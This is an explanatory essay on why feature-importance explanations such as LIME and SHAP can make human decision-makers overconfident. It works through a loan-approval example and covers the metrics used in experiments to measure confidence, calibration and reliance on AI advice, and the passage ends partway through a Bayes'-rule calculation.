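# Why feature-importance explanations can make decision-makers overconfident

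## What do feature-importance explanations tell a decision-maker?

A feature-importance explanation, also called a feature attribution, shows how much each input pushed an AI system's prediction up or down. Lenders, hospitals and employment agencies use predictive models to advise the people who make the final decisions, and the explanation appears next to the prediction, often as a bar chart. Its designers hoped that seeing what went into a prediction would help people judge when to accept it. Experiments have had mixed results. In some, people who saw explanations became more confident in their decisions, or more willing to follow the AI, but their decisions were no more accurate. In others, the explanations had no such effect, or had the opposite one.

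A loan officer is reviewing an application. The lender's model estimates an 80% risk that the applicant will default, or stop making repayments. A small chart below that number starts at 30%, the risk the model would report without data on the applicant's existing debt or late payments. A bar for existing debt adds 30 percentage points and a bar for late payments adds 20, bringing the total to 80%. The model only advises the officer, who can approve or refuse the loan.

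Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, put people in nearly this position. Forty participants in moderated sessions and 107 crowd workers online played private lenders on a fictional crowd-lending platform, which showed a predicted default risk for every loan request. The predictions came from a random forest, which takes a majority vote among decision trees (100 in this case), and the data were a public set of 614 loan requests. Each explanation started from 32%, the share of requests in the data that ended in default. The screen shaded a fact about the borrower red if it raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by seven percentage points.

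### How software produces the bars

The officer's chart is a local explanation, which means it explains a single prediction. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across a whole data set. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) makes this distinction. A global explanation might show that, across all applicants, debt affects this lender's predictions more than any other feature. Neither kind can replace the other, because a feature that matters a great deal overall may matter little in a particular case, and vice versa. Software can combine many local explanations into a global one, as *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) did with three medical data sets, one of them covering the mortality of 14,407 people. An officer who reviews applications one at a time has to combine the local explanations in her head.

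LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), one of two methods that come up often in this field, was introduced in Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It explains a model's output without using the model's inner workings. It makes many altered copies of the case by switching some features off, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies most like the original more heavily. The bars show the weights in that sum.

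SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), also gives each feature one number, but calculates it using game theory. Lundberg and Lee pointed out that LIME weights its copies by rules of thumb, so its bars may not add up to the prediction. SHAP's bars add up to the prediction, at least when the software can compute them exactly.

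For a photograph, the explanation is a heatmap instead of a bar chart. LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, greys some of them out, and highlights the patches that count in favour of the predicted label. Other heatmap methods, such as Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, use gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. Covert and colleagues found that 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, all work by removing features and measuring how the prediction changes.

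### The Shapley rule, and what it merges

Shapley values answer a question about fair pay. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up that day. How much of the profit should each of them get? The rule is to let the employees arrive one at a time, note how much each arrival adds, and average over all the orders in which they could have come. For a prediction, features take the place of employees and the predicted risk takes the place of the profit:

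$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the full set of $n$ features, $S$ is any group of features without feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when the model has only the features in $S$. The term in brackets is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

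The loan model predicts 0.30 with neither feature known, 0.50 with debt alone, 0.40 with late payments alone, and 0.80 with both. We can add the two features in two orders.

| Order of arrival | Debt adds | Late payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, then late payments | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Late payments, then debt | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The two contributions sum to 0.50, which is exactly the rise from 0.30 to 0.80.

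In the four predictions, debt alone raises the risk by 0.20 and late payments alone raise it by 0.10, but together they raise it by 0.50. That is 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects, because the model scores debt as much worse in someone who also pays late. Neither feature produces this extra 0.20 on its own, so the Shapley rule gives half to each. Debt gets 0.20 + 0.10 and late payments get 0.10 + 0.10. The officer sees a bar for each feature, but the bars don't show that two fifths of the increase depends on both facts being present.

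Suppose a rival lender's model gives 0.30, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.80 in the same four situations. Debt now adds 0.30 and late payments add 0.20 regardless of which is added first, so the two don't interact, but the chart is identical. Then the applicant proves that the late payments belong to someone else with the same name, and the officer removes them from the file. Going by the chart, she would subtract 0.20 from 0.80 and expect 0.60. The rival's model does return 0.60, but hers returns 0.50. If both lenders refuse anything above 0.55, hers would approve the loan and the rival would refuse it, despite the identical charts.

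Lundberg and colleagues, who invented the method, wrote in 2019 that one number per feature loses the distinction between a feature's own effect and its interactions. They offered a more detailed display, SHAP interaction values, which is a grid with each feature's own effect on the diagonal and the joint effects in the other cells. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) sets out the arithmetic, with the same equal split. For the loan, the grid would show 0.20 and 0.10 on the diagonal and 0.10 in each remaining cell. An officer could then see the interaction but would have to read four numbers instead of two, and the grid grows quickly with more features.

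*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares a feature's effect on its own with its effect alongside the others (for debt in the loan case, 0.20 against 0.40) and gives the feature a label such as standalone, amplified or redundant. Across eight real data sets and six families of model, 45–57% of the pairs of features with nearly identical SHAP values got different labels. That share depends partly on how small an effect the analyst chooses to ignore, and the labels can't be checked against a known answer on real data. On test problems where Oh knew the underlying logic, though, the labels matched it in 95% of cases. The loan example therefore seems ordinary rather than contrived.

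The example also doesn't explain how a model can make a prediction without the debt figure. A model expects a value for every input, so the software must fill the gap with a value drawn at random from applicants, or only from applicants who resemble this one in other respects. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that never used body mass index. When the software filled gaps from similar people, body mass index was still assigned a large contribution, because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which did influence the predictions. Random filling avoids this, but it can feed the model combinations that no real person has. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of the field that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They cite an earlier comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation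 between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A loan officer who sees one chart from one method can't tell which assumptions shaped it or whether another method would disagree.

### What the chart leaves out

The Shapley formula uses only the model's outputs, not whether the applicant in fact repaid. Two applicants with the same debts and late payments get the same chart, even if one defaults and the other pays every instalment, and the bars add up whether the prediction is right or wrong. The model in Chromik and colleagues' study correctly classified 83% of the requests kept for testing. The researchers deliberately included a much higher share of errors on their opening screen, where the model had misclassified eight of the sixteen requests. The same calculation produced the shading for both the correct and the incorrect predictions.

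The chart also doesn't show whether the model is sound. In *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) list poor generalisation as one pitfall, where a model fits its training data but fails on new cases. If the lender trained its model on loans from boom years, the chart would accurately show how much weight the model puts on debt, but not that the boom is over.

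The easiest mistake to make with the chart is probably to read it as showing causation. A bar of 0.30 for debt means that the model's output goes up when the model receives this applicant's debt figure. Chen and colleagues note that the usual form of SHAP involves interventions on the model's inputs, but not on the things in the world those inputs describe. Finding out whether clearing the debt would make this applicant more likely to repay requires evidence about borrowers. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues warn against inferring such effects from a model's behavior in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, on the SHAP project's documentation site.

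*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) gives the example of a model that rates a jobseeker as likely to stay unemployed for a long time, with the age group "56+" among the features that contributed most. The explanation shows only that age affected the model's rating, but a counsellor will easily take it to mean that age keeps people out of work, which may or may not be true.

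### Why designers expected the charts to expose errors

Although these charts leave out so much, researchers expected them to help people catch mistakes because readers could check them against their own knowledge. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a model that predicts flu, with sneezing and headache counting for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counting against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu and accept or reject the prediction. Some faults would be obvious at once. In one data set, the patient's identification number happened to correlate with the diagnosis, and a model could score well by using it. Somebody looking only at predictions would struggle to discover this, but a bar chart would show the identification number among the reasons. Lundberg and Lee shared the expectation, and wrote that interpreting a model correctly "engenders appropriate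 user trust".

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested the idea on 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. The students saw ten new photographs with the classifier's predictions, two of which were wrong, and then the same photographs with the patches that decided each prediction highlighted. After they saw these explanations, the number who trusted the classifier to work in the real world fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

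This early result supports the designers' argument for one kind of fault, where the classifier uses a feature that anyone could recognise as irrelevant. The students already knew what a spurious cue was. They also all saw the photographs twice, so the second look may account for some of the change. And they were judging a whole model, whereas the loan officer has to judge one prediction. A sensible model would use debt and late payments, so her knowledge of lending gives her no reason to object to the chart, even if this applicant will repay in full.

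The same paper gives a contrasting example, in which an image network from Google labelled an acoustic guitar as an electric one and the explanation highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues write that this kind of explanation increases trust in the classifier "even if the top predicted class is wrong", because it shows that the classifier is not behaving unreasonably. They consider this an advantage of the method, and it may be one for someone deciding whether to deploy the network. But a reasonable-looking explanation gives someone who has to act on a single label no evidence that the label is correct.

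### Confidence, trust, perceived understanding and reliance

"Trust" has several meanings in that remark. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a model to behave reasonably from trusting a prediction enough to act on it, and other researchers record something close to the second as reliance. The experiments are hard to compare unless one distinguishes four things.

Confidence is a person's stated certainty that her own decision is correct. Trust is how dependable or competent she thinks the AI is. Perceived understanding is how well she thinks she understands how the model works, though a test may show that she understands it less well. Reliance is the behaviour of agreeing with the AI's advice or switching to it, which an observer can record without asking her anything.

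Suppose the loan officer sees debt and late payments on the chart and feels that she knows how the model works, so her perceived understanding is high. Her trust in the software is low because she has seen it make mistakes before. The applicant has shown her a signed contract for a house sale that will clear the debt, so she approves the loan against the model's advice, which means there is no reliance. She is 90% certain that this is the right decision. A researcher who asked only whether she understood the model might report that the explanation had worked, without learning whether she followed the advice or how sure she was.

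Studies differ in which of these they measure. Chromik and colleagues asked participants to rate their understanding of the model on a seven-point scale, then tested that understanding with eight questions about what the model would predict and collected a confidence rating for each answer. Those ratings measured confidence in guesses about the model, not in decisions about whom to lend to. Wan and colleagues came closer to the officer's situation. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors at six job centres of a European public employment agency received a model's rating of each jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment. At three of the centres, they also saw the six features that had contributed most according to SHAP. Each counsellor kept or overrode the model's rating, which measured reliance, and then rated her confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. The two measures were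 separate, since a counsellor could override the model with a confidence of 5 or keep its rating with a confidence of 2.

To tell whether someone is overconfident, we also need to know the actual outcomes. A person is overconfident when her average stated confidence is higher than the share of her decisions that are correct, with both on the same scale. A single loan decision can't show this, because someone who is 90% sure should expect to be wrong one time in ten. A rise in confidence after she sees a chart doesn't show it either if her decisions have improved by as much.

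## How is overconfidence measured in a single session?

To test whether explanations make people overconfident, a researcher needs many decisions with known outcomes and a comparison group that makes the same decisions without explanations. Most researchers get both from a single-session study, in which each participant takes part once, usually for a few minutes to an hour. They show participants old cases with the outcomes hidden, such as loans already repaid or defaulted on, and compare the participants' answers with what happened.

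Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) ran a typical experiment of this kind in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* They recruited 300 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Half judged whether criminal defendants had reoffended within two years, and half judged whether people in census data had a high income. Each task had three groups of 50. One group saw only the facts of each case, another also saw an AI's prediction, and the third saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanation was a short rule listing facts that were enough to determine the prediction. This differs from a feature-importance explanation, but an experiment on feature-importance bar charts would run the same way.

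After ten practice cases, each participant judged 50 more. For each case, participants read a description, chose between two answers, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and learned whether they were right. The median participant finished in 18 minutes. The AI was right on about 84% of the income cases and 69% of the reoffending cases, so the researchers knew how well someone would do by always agreeing with it.

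Some people are generally more confident than others, and some know more about the task. Random assignment spreads these differences evenly across the groups, on average, so a researcher can attribute a large enough gap between groups to what they saw. The group that saw predictions without explanations matters as much as the group with no AI. Alufaisan and colleagues note that without the predictions-only group, they would probably have credited the explanations with an improvement that the predictions had already produced.

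### Showing the advice at once or after a first answer

In that experiment, participants saw the case and the advice together, which researchers call a concurrent design. In this design, if a loan officer refuses an applicant and the AI also recommended refusal, researchers can't tell whether the advice influenced her or whether she would have refused anyway.

A sequential design deals with this by recording an unaided answer first. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, because the participant judges the case, hears from an advisor, and then makes a final decision. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used this design with 200 people recruited through Prolific, who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Participants classified each review as genuine or fake and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's verdict, and for half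 of them LIME highlighted the words that had counted most for or against it. Participants could then change their answer, and they rated their confidence again. They judged 16 reviews this way, without feedback on how they were doing.

The AI in the hotel study was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose 16 reviews so that it would be wrong on eight. Experimenters often raise the share of errors this way because an AI that is rarely wrong gives people few chances to follow bad advice. Participants can also follow advice without having read the explanation. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which used the same sequence of steps, checked for this by asking participants to identify the features the AI had highlighted.

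Recording a first answer has drawbacks too. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) analyse concurrent designs because many real decision-makers never form a separate opinion before they see the advice. They also warn that people may anchor on their first answer, staying close to it because they have committed to it. According to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), however, researchers report anchoring on the AI's recommendation more often when it comes first, and asking for a provisional decision helps to reduce overreliance. An explanation could therefore look more harmful in a concurrent study than in a sequential one, even with the same cases and AI. The concurrent result is probably the better guide to how an officer will behave when her screen shows the 80% risk as soon as she opens the file.

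### From confidence ratings to overconfidence

Suppose that the researcher asks for confidence as a percentage. Write $c_i$ for the confidence in decision $i$, as a number from 0 to 1, and let $x_i$ be 1 if the decision is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Over $N$ decisions, mean overconfidence is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i$$

Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, as *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* (2014) also defines it. A negative result means underconfidence.

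Two groups of loan officers each decide 20 applications, and each group gets 13 right, or 65%. The officers without explanations report 70% confidence in each decision, so they are overconfident by 5 percentage points. The officers with explanations report 78% confidence in each decision, so they are overconfident by 13 points. The explanations raise confidence by 8 points without improving accuracy.

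Researchers often report the Brier score as well, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - x_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Someone who is always certain and always right scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. For the officers without explanations, each of the 13 correct decisions adds $(0.70-1)^2 = 0.09$ and each of the seven wrong ones adds $0.70^2 = 0.49$. The total is 4.60, and dividing by 20 gives 0.230. With explanations, each correct decision adds 0.0484 and each wrong one adds 0.6084, for a score of about 0.244. The extra confidence increased the penalty for each wrong decision by more than it reduced the penalty for each correct one.

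These officers give the same confidence for every application, but a more realistic officer would be surer about some than others. Suppose she gives 80% on ten applications and gets eight right, and gives 60% on the other ten and gets five right. Her average confidence is still 70% and her accuracy is still 65%, so she is overconfident by the same 5 points. But her ratings now give some indication of which decisions to double-check.

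A calibration curve plots the share of correct answers at each level of confidence. A perfectly calibrated person falls on the diagonal, where the two are equal. This officer is on the diagonal at 80% and below it at 60%, where only half of her decisions are correct, so all of her overconfidence comes from the applications she was less sure about. The average couldn't have shown this, and it can even be zero when she is badly overconfident on some decisions and just as underconfident on others. However, the curve needs a lot of data. *Russian Norms for 500 General-Knowledge Questions* (2020) repeats a recommendation of 200 answers at each confidence level, far more than one person gives in a session. Researchers therefore pool everyone's answers, but a pooled curve can look good because overconfident and underconfident participants cancel out.

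Discrimination is how much higher a person's confidence is on correct decisions than on wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the type 2 ROC curve. To draw the curve, the researcher picks a cut-off for "high confidence" and calculates the share of correct decisions and the share of wrong decisions that reach it. She plots one share against the other and repeats this for every cut-off. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 means that confidence is no guide to correctness, and 1 means that every correct decision got a higher confidence rating than every wrong one.

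The officer who gave 80% and 60% made 13 correct decisions and seven wrong ones, which makes 91 pairs of one correct and one wrong decision. The correct decision had the higher rating in 40 pairs, and the ratings were tied in 41. Each tie counts as half, so her area is $(40 + 20.5)/91$, or about 0.66. This is fairly ordinary, since *The development of metacognitive ability in adolescence* (2013) found areas between 0.60 and 0.80 in a visual task on which participants were right about 71% of the time.

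If explanations then add 8 points to every one of her ratings, her results change as follows.

| Confidence ratings (13 of 20 correct in each row) | Overconfidence | Brier score | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on all 20 | 5 points | 0.230 | 0.50 |
| 78% on all 20 | 13 points | 0.244 | 0.50 |
| 80% on ten (8 correct), 60% on ten (5 correct) | 5 points | 0.210 | 0.66 |
| 88% on ten (8 correct), 68% on ten (5 correct) | 13 points | 0.224 | 0.66 |

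Adding the same amount to every rating leaves the area unchanged, because the order of the ratings stays the same. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (2021) counts this as an advantage over a simple correlation between confidence and accuracy. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, also criticise that correlation for being sensitive to a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings. But because the area doesn't change, a study reporting only discrimination would miss the rise in overconfidence.

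The Brier score has the opposite problem of mixing everything together. The officer in the bottom row is overconfident by 13 points and still has a better score than the officers in the top row, who are overconfident by 5. To separate the two influences, researchers split the score into parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is, confusingly, the name for calibration error, the average squared distance from the diagonal, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much accuracy at each confidence level differs from overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the share of correct decisions and is $0.65 \times 0.35 = 0.2275$ here. Resolution is zero in the top two rows because each has only one confidence level. The calibration error is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ without explanations and $0.13^2 = 0.0169$ with them, and that difference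 accounts for the whole change in the Brier score.

### Why a rating of 4 out of 5 is not 80%

In many studies, participants rate their confidence on a scale instead of giving a percentage. Alufaisan and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 5, as did Wan and colleagues in their study with job-centre counsellors, and Schemmer and colleagues used one from 1 to 7. Researchers can't subtract accuracy from these ratings, because a rating of 4, for example, doesn't correspond to a set probability of being right.

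Suppose a participant's confidence ratings average 4 out of 5 and 78% of her decisions are correct. If we divide 4 by 5 to get 80%, she is overconfident by 2 percentage points. If 1 means 0% and 5 means 100%, a 4 is 75%, and she is underconfident by 3 points. But a pure guess between two possible answers is right half the time, so perhaps 1 should mean 50%. A 4 is then 87.5%, and she is overconfident by 9.5 points. Whether she counts as overconfident here depends only on the conversion, since her behaviour is the same in all three cases. All three conversions also assume equal steps between ratings, and she may not have used the scale that way.

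Ratings like these are still useful for comparisons. If two randomly assigned groups are equally accurate and one gives higher ratings, that group has become more confident relative to its accuracy, provided both groups use the scale in the same way. The researcher still won't know whether that group went from well calibrated to overconfident or from underconfident to well calibrated. The results also need to be reported consistently. Schemmer and colleagues write that confidence rose more in the group with explanations, but their table gives an average gain of 0.06 points for that group and 0.19 for the other, so it's unclear which group gained more.

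Discrimination can be measured without a percentage scale, because the area under the curve depends only on the order of the ratings. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (2019) computed this area from a six-point scale. Ratings can also help to predict behaviour. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 206 trials, among 27 participants, in which the participant had initially disagreed with the AI. Higher confidence on a five-point scale was associated with lower odds of adopting the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58).

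Alufaisan and colleagues found that people were more often right when they gave higher confidence ratings, with a correlation of 0.48 within individuals, and described the ratings as "fairly well-calibrated". The correlation is evidence of discrimination but not of calibration, because it would be just as high if every participant were 20 points too sure of every decision.

### Paying people to report honestly

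A participant who gains nothing from an accurate confidence rating may click whatever is quickest, or may want to look decisive. Alufaisan and colleagues paid everyone a flat $4. Schemmer and colleagues added 12 cents for every correct decision, which rewarded good decisions but not accurate confidence ratings.

Some ways of paying people for accurate confidence ratings reward exaggeration. Suppose an officer privately thinks she has a 70% chance of being right, and the researcher docks her pay in proportion to the gap between her stated confidence and the outcome. If she reports 70%, her expected gap is $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. If she claims to be certain, her expected gap is 0.30, so she can expect to lose less pay by exaggerating.

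Squaring the gap, as the Brier score does, fixes the problem. If she believes that her chance is $p$ and reports $r$, her expected penalty is

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

She can't control the last term, so she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting $r = p$. If $p$ is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for claiming certainty and 0.25 for reporting 50%. Economists and statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

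*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) used this kind of payment. Its 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer, and in the final phase each had a chance of winning a $4 bonus that depended on their Brier score. An estimate of 20% is equivalent to answering "not cancer" with 80% confidence, so the score works the same way as for the loan officers. At the start, participants classified roughly 70% of the cells correctly, yet almost half of their estimates were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. In two of the three groups, that share was essentially unchanged in the final phase, despite the bonus. The paper also cites earlier work in which proper scoring rules didn't improve calibration. The payment gives people a reason to report what they believe, but they can still misjudge their own accuracy.

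Other experimenters ask people to bet. *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition* (2016) used the size of a wager, on a five-point scale, as an indirect measure of confidence. People lose something if they bet wrong, but the size of their wager also depends on how much they like to gamble, and like other ratings it has no fixed conversion into a percentage.

### The hard-easy effect

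The choice of cases can make the same people look overconfident or underconfident. People tend to overestimate their chances of being right on hard decisions and underestimate them on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure* (2012) found this effect among nurses in a realistic clinical simulation, and *Normative study of 500 general-knowledge of true-false questions for Russian young adults* (2024) found a marked effect in a quiz.

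Researchers disagree about how much of the effect reflects a flaw in people's judgment and how much comes from the way experimenters sort the cases. Suppose that half the loan applications are easy, so that an officer gets 90% of them right, and half are hard, so that she gets 50% right. If she can't tell the two kinds apart, she should be 70% confident in every decision, and with that confidence she is perfectly calibrated over the whole pile. But when the experimenter sorts the applications by difficulty, she appears overconfident by 20 points on the hard ones and underconfident by 20 on the easy ones. *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making* (2014) describes this mechanism. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* (2021) showed that a model based on correct inference from uncertain evidence produces the same pattern.

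Chance adds to the effect when the experimenter judges difficulty from the participants' own results. Some questions are classed as hard because participants were unlucky on them. Bad luck lowers accuracy without lowering confidence, so participants appear overconfident on those questions.

In the loan example, the two errors cancel when all the cases are averaged together, so sorting can't explain any overconfidence that remains. According to *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, critics attribute this remaining overconfidence to experimenters picking too many tricky questions, which are exceptions to what usually holds in the world. When researchers sample questions at random from a natural setting, overconfidence often shrinks or disappears. The study of nurses takes the more traditional view that people fail to appreciate how difficult a task is. Both explanations could be true. A nurse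 who can't tell a hard case from an easy one is missing something that a better-informed nurse might notice, even if her confidence is reasonable given what she does notice.

The criticism about tricky items applies especially to studies of AI advice, because they often select cases based on where the AI makes mistakes. In the hotel study, participants got only about 55% of the reviews right before they saw any advice. Someone whose confidence matches their accuracy on ordinary reviews could look badly overconfident on these. Comparing the groups is safer than relying on either group's score, because the cases were selected in the same way for everyone. In the loan example, the scores of 5 and 13 would both change with different applications, but the hard-easy effect can't explain the 8-point gap if the groups were equally accurate. It could explain the gap if one group also made better decisions,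 because the task was then effectively easier for that group.

### Measuring reliance

Researchers measure reliance by comparing participants' decisions with the AI's advice. The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the advice. In a sequential study, they can also compute the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the participant changed their answer to match the AI's.

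When the answer is a number, they can use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}|}$$

If the loan officer first puts the risk of default at 40%, sees the model's estimate of 80%, and settles on 60%, she has moved halfway to the model's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the model, and 1 means she adopted its estimate. None of these measures depends on whether the advice was right.

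Overreliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. Measuring them takes more care than these definitions suggest. Suppose an officer in a sequential study decides 20 applications with an AI that is right on 14 of them.

| First answer | AI's advice | Applications | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 9 | Keeps all 9 |
| Right | Wrong | 3 | Keeps 2, switches on 1 |
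| Wrong | Right | 5 | Keeps 2, switches on 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Keeps all 3 |

Her final decision matched the AI's on 16 of the 20 applications, so the agreement fraction is 80%. She switched to the AI's decision in four of the eight disagreements, so the switch fraction is 50%.

The AI was wrong on six applications, and her final decision matched the wrong advice on four of them. That suggests an overreliance of 67%. But on three of those four she had already made the same mistake by herself. Schemmer and colleagues argue that it makes a major difference, ethically as well as statistically, whether an AI talked someone into an error or she would have made it anyway. They therefore leave out cases where the first answer and the advice agree, and compute two ratios from the rest:

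$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches from a wrong answer to right advice}}{\text{all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice}}$$

The officer took right advice in three of the five cases where she needed it, so her relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 60%. She resisted wrong advice in two of three cases, so her relative self-reliance (RSR) is 67%. Neither ratio means much alone, because someone who never changes her mind has a perfect RSR and a RAIR of zero, and someone who always gives in has the reverse. In the hotel study, the group with highlighted words had a RAIR of 39%, compared with 30% for the other group. Their RSRs were 69% and 72% respectively, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

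The two ratios discard some of the data. Only eight of the officer's 20 decisions count toward them. The ratios also can't be calculated in a concurrent study, because there is no first answer.

### Why more agreement need not mean more overconfidence

It's tempting to treat a rise in agreement as a sign that people have become overconfident. Schoeffer and colleagues show why this can be wrong. Take an AI that is right on 70% of two-option decisions, and a person who has no idea when it is wrong. If she agrees with it at random on a share $A$ of the cases, her expected accuracy is

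$$0.7A + 0.3(1 - A)$$

because she is right when she follows correct advice and also when she happens to reject wrong advice. Agreeing more often makes her more accurate, although she is no better at spotting the AI's errors. Adding confidence ratings gives the following.

| Agreement with the AI | Decisions correct | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
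| 70% | 58% | 70% | 12 points |
| 90% | 66% | 70% | 4 points |
| 90% | 66% | 80% | 14 points |

Her agreement rises from 50% to 90% over the first three rows, and her overconfidence falls from 20 points to 4. In the last row, her agreement stays at 90% but her overconfidence rises to 14 points, because only her confidence has changed. If the AI were right on exactly half the cases, as in the hotel study, and she agreed with it at random, her accuracy would be 50% however often she agreed.

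Accuracy alone is also a poor guide to reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and two explanations that each raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, people cut their agreement with the AI from 50% to 30% and reject all of its wrong advice. With the second, they raise their agreement to 90% and reject only correct advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how likely a person is to follow the AI from how well she can tell cases apart. It also compares her results with the best anyone could do by combining her predictions with the AI's.

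Combined scores can mislead in the same way. *Appropriate reliance* usually means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, and some studies report it as a single percentage. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised that percentage by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the AI's advice did not detectably depend on whether the advice was right. In one of the comparisons, people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The paper cautions against reading the higher score as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

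### What 22 studies measured

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed how researchers handle these choices. It kept 22 peer-reviewed experiments with an objective measure of appropriate reliance, out of 729 search results going back to 2018. Because it excluded studies that recorded only agreement, switching or accuracy, its sample probably overstates how careful the field is.

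Even the studies in this group did not share a standard measure. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 overreliance, ten RAIR, nine RSR, and eight each underreliance, agreement and switching. Only one used the weight of advice. Twenty studies used a sequential design and four a concurrent one, with some using both. Participants were typically crowd workers or other laypeople, and seven studies used a simulated AI instead of a real model.

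Raees and Papangelis trace much of the variety to three ways of classifying the same behaviour. The three differ, for example, when the officer's first answer is right, the AI agrees, and she keeps her answer. Ten studies took the view that Raees and Papangelis call traditional, which counts this as appropriate reliance because she followed correct advice. Ten took Schemmer and colleagues' view, which excludes the case because the advice may have made no difference. The remaining two took a "dominance" view, which classifies reliance by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision, and counts this case as beneficial reliance.

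Studies also use different formulas for overreliance. Raees and Papangelis define it as the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the advice, divided by all initial disagreements. For the officer with 20 applications, that is one in eight, or 12.5%, whereas counting every wrong recommendation she ended up following gave 67%. Two papers could report those two figures for the same behaviour, so a reader can't compare overreliance across studies without checking each study's formula.

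Only eight of the 22 studies had participants report how confident they were in their decisions. The other 14 could show whether people followed wrong advice more often, but could not measure overconfidence.

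## Does a plausible explanation show that the prediction is right?

An explanation is plausible if it looks reasonable to the person reading it. A loan officer who sees a plausible feature-importance chart may become more confident in the model's prediction. Her added confidence is justified only if plausible charts are more common among correct predictions than among wrong ones. If they are equally common among both, seeing one is no evidence that the prediction is correct.

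Suppose the model is right about 70% of applicants, and its charts look plausible to the officer for 90% of the right predictions and 80% of the wrong ones. These figures are invented for illustration. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a prediction is right once she has seen a plausible chart:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{plausible}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.63}{0.87} \approx 0.72$$

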